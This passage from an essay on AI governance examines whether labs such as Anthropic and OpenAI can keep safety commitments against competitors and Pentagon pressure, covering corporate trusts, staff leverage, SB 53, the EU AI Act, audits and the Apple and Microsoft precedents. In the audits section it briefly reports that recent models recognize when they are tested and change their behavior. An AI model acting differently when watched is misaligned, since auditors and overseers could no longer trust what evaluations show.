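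A promise therefore binds when breaking it costs more than keeping it, or when someone else has the power to change it. Suppose a lab gains G by breaking a promise and loses L if outsiders find out, which happens with probability p. If it cares only about its own interests, it keeps the promise when

p × L > G

If breaking a promise is worth $1 billion to a lab and discovery would cost it $3 billion in lost customers, the lab keeps the promise only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. That chance may be close to zero on a classified network.

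Competitors increase G because a lab that restrains itself can lose customers to them. A government can also increase G by offering contracts, but it has other powers too: it can punish a lab for keeping its promise, change the law, or keep a breach secret. A device that protects a commitment against competitors may therefore fail against a government.

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic's chief executive, who had the power to lift the company's red lines. The threat would have been less useful if only an outside body had held that power, although Hegseth might still have punished the company as a warning to others.

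### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this legal form because it allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

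Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investors could now bring such a case against Anthropic, but a person harmed by one of its models could not.

Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who already want to give up money. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, even if they had distrusted him. A public benefit corporation could have considered other factors. The few public benefit corporations that trade publicly, such as Warby Parker and Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic, so they offer little guidance.

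The trust gives some power to people with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its November stock-market listing, the trust elects four of the seven directors through a special share. The seven founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares that mostly carry no vote. Investors who dislike a delayed model or a lost contract can sell their shares but cannot remove Amodei.

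The trust has less power than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees can advise and choose directors but have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement that managers let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

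The board can also contest one of the trust's four choices. If the board's nominating committee rejects the trust's candidate for that seat, employees vote on the matter, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The trust can therefore count on only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

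In October 2026 the trust did not have its majority on the board, because one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. That left three directors on each side. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the chief executive broke ties under the rules before the listing. Dario Amodei could therefore have cast the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

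It is also unclear who could abolish the trust. Its special share has no expiry date, whereas the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. But Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported days before the filing that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's governing terms.

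Anthropic designed the trust to counter commercial pressure. The trust did not stop the company from dropping the pause pledge, and no public evidence shows that it influenced the refusal of the Pentagon's terms two days later. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects that one of the four trustees runs a leading national security think tank. He is Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security. Another trustee, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

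Their backgrounds don't show that they would side with the Pentagon, and officials might listen to them more readily than to Amodei. But the trust has no power to resist a federal order. Anthropic's structure helps it resist government pressure only indirectly, by keeping investors from forcing out founders who refuse a contract, and it also keeps investors from stopping founders who decide to give in.

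### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's board had clear legal authority when it fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, but the directors' legal power was still of little use once the staff could leave for Microsoft.

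Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI also agreed with California's attorney general that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI cannot change this agreement without involving a state official, whereas it could edit its 2018 charter alone.

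The committee still has to use its power against people its members know well. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but can't vote.

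The committee has not publicly halted a release, so its independence remains untested. Its stated power covers safety and security, and it is unclear whether that would let it block a military contract. California's attorney general may be able to hold OpenAI to its agreement when investors object, but has no authority over the Pentagon's demands.

### What staff can do

Employees have leverage because labs compete for a small number of researchers. In 2018 they got Google to give up Project Maven, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated after the board, which was meant to keep the company to its mission, fired him. The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman, because his firing put a planned share sale at risk.

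In late February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the terms Anthropic had refused. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. A joint letter is a sensible response because it shows staff at each company that their counterparts would support a refusal.

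OpenAI made its deal on February 27 anyway, and Google signed two months later. The letter showed what staff wanted, but most signers stayed in their jobs. OpenAI's employees had far more leverage in 2023, when nearly all of them were ready to leave together and had another employer ready to hire them.

That leverage may also shrink. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If this succeeds, a company will depend less on any particular researcher and worry less about threats to resign.

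Anthropic's staff have gained one formal power, a class of shares that lets them vote on limited matters, including the disputed board seat. Those votes could help either the trust or the founders in a conflict between them, but the shares don't give employees a vote on military contracts.

### Laws that apply to every supplier

A law can remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says one of the company's aims is for AI safety to be "a universal practice backstopped by law".

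California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against employees who report certain dangers. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Several companies have weakened their frameworks without announcing it. The law makes that harder, but a developer can still weaken its framework if it discloses the change.

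The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which means it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter the company, though a lawsuit by the attorney general could damage its reputation.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

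Neither the Act nor the code helps much with military uses. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the code sets no limits on military use. European regulators can therefore check how Anthropic tests a model it sells to the public but cannot enforce the company's two red lines against the Pentagon.

A law could also bind the customer. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of weapons that kill without human authorization and of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could not avoid such a law by switching suppliers. The "all lawful uses" clause would also then help the labs, because it would not cover a use that Congress had banned.

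A defense secretary can change a directive with a memorandum but cannot repeal a statute. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 for a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. The executive branch might still break such a law in secret, so inspectors, courts and whistleblowers would need a way to find out.

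### Audits and agreements between rivals

Auditors make promises more credible by raising the chance that someone discovers a breach, but they usually cannot impose a penalty themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds that labs' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. Rost rates the accountability of the US medical device regulator as strong because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorization. The ratings are one person's judgment, but the regulator clearly has powers that a private auditor lacks.

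Auditors also face a technical problem. Rost notes that recent models can recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior, so even full access to a model's weights and training records may not be enough. The auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord could still catch a missed test or a false statement, but they could not examine how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network unless the government gave them access.

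Rivals can also bind each other. Felstead lists several forms of cooperation, from sharing accident reports to agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share safety information, though the details of the agreement are mostly secret.

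A joint pause would do more to relieve competitive pressure, but it would also carry more legal risk, because companies that agree to hold back products are restricting output. US antitrust agencies had guidelines on how competitors could collaborate until 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs even if they would win it, and proposes clearer guidance or legal protection for safety work.

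An agreement among labs to refuse the Pentagon's terms would be riskier still. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington defense lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. AI labs could say that, unlike the lawyers, they weren't seeking more money and wanted only to limit dangerous uses. But the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, is part of the administration they would be refusing.

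The Defense Production Act offers a way around part of this problem. Besides the powers Hegseth threatened to use, it gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defense. An administration could use it to let labs coordinate on security or perhaps a pause, but would be very unlikely to sponsor an agreement to refuse its contracts.

### How Apple and Microsoft could refuse

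In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a work iPhone that one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting had used. Apple would have had to write software that disabled some of the phone's protections. It refused and challenged the order. In late March the government said it had gained access with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply.

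Apple was able to refuse because it had designed the phone so that it could not simply hand over the contents. The FBI relied on a vague eighteenth-century law, and Apple sold mainly to the public, many of whom valued privacy. Competitors including Google and Microsoft supported Apple in court. The government also had no large Apple contract to cancel.

Apple was less able to refuse in Britain, where a statute lets ministers secretly order companies to provide access to data. After reports of such an order in February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. It avoided building a way around the encryption, but those users lost the protection.

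In Microsoft's case, the state was already using its product. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated again, found support for parts of the report, and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

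Microsoft could enforce its ban on mass surveillance of civilians because it ran the servers and could disable accounts. The contract was small for a company with annual revenue of more than $280 billion, and Israel could not shut it out of the American market. Months of staff protests added to the pressure. But Microsoft said it did not look at the customer's content, and it acted only after journalists had exposed the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may have largely continued with a different supplier.

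### Competitors and states

The devices give different protection against competitors and against the US government.

| Device | Who can undo it | Against competitors | Against the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust and founders' share | Mostly the founders and trustees | Strong if the founders want restraint | Indirect, because investors cannot punish a refusal |
| OpenAI's foundation | Its directors, under an agreement with California | Potentially strong, but untested | Little |
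| Staff pressure | Staff who give up, or managers who can replace them | Strong when many threaten to leave | Weak in 2026 |
| SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | Legislatures | Moderate, since rivals have similar duties | None on military use |
| A statute limiting the Pentagon | Congress | Strong | Strong if someone can detect breaches |
| Outside audit | The lab, unless a law requires it | Helps rivals trust each other | Weak on classified systems |
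| An agreement between rivals | Any member, or a court | Strong if members can check compliance | Weak, and legally risky |

A statute limiting the Pentagon is the strongest protection against both, but a lab cannot pass one. A lab can control how much it depends on the government. Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic were able to refuse because little of their revenue came from the government they were refusing. It is harder for a lab to protect itself against losing private customers who fear the government's reaction, and Anthropic did lose customers this way.

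A lab could also follow Apple and build a product that cannot easily do what the lab has promised to prevent. It might train a model to refuse mass surveillance and keep no unrestricted version. The government would then need the lab's engineers to build something new, which Rozenshtein thinks would be harder to compel. However, the September ruling lets the Pentagon treat such training as "manipulation" and exclude the product, so the lab could keep its commitment but would probably lose its military business.
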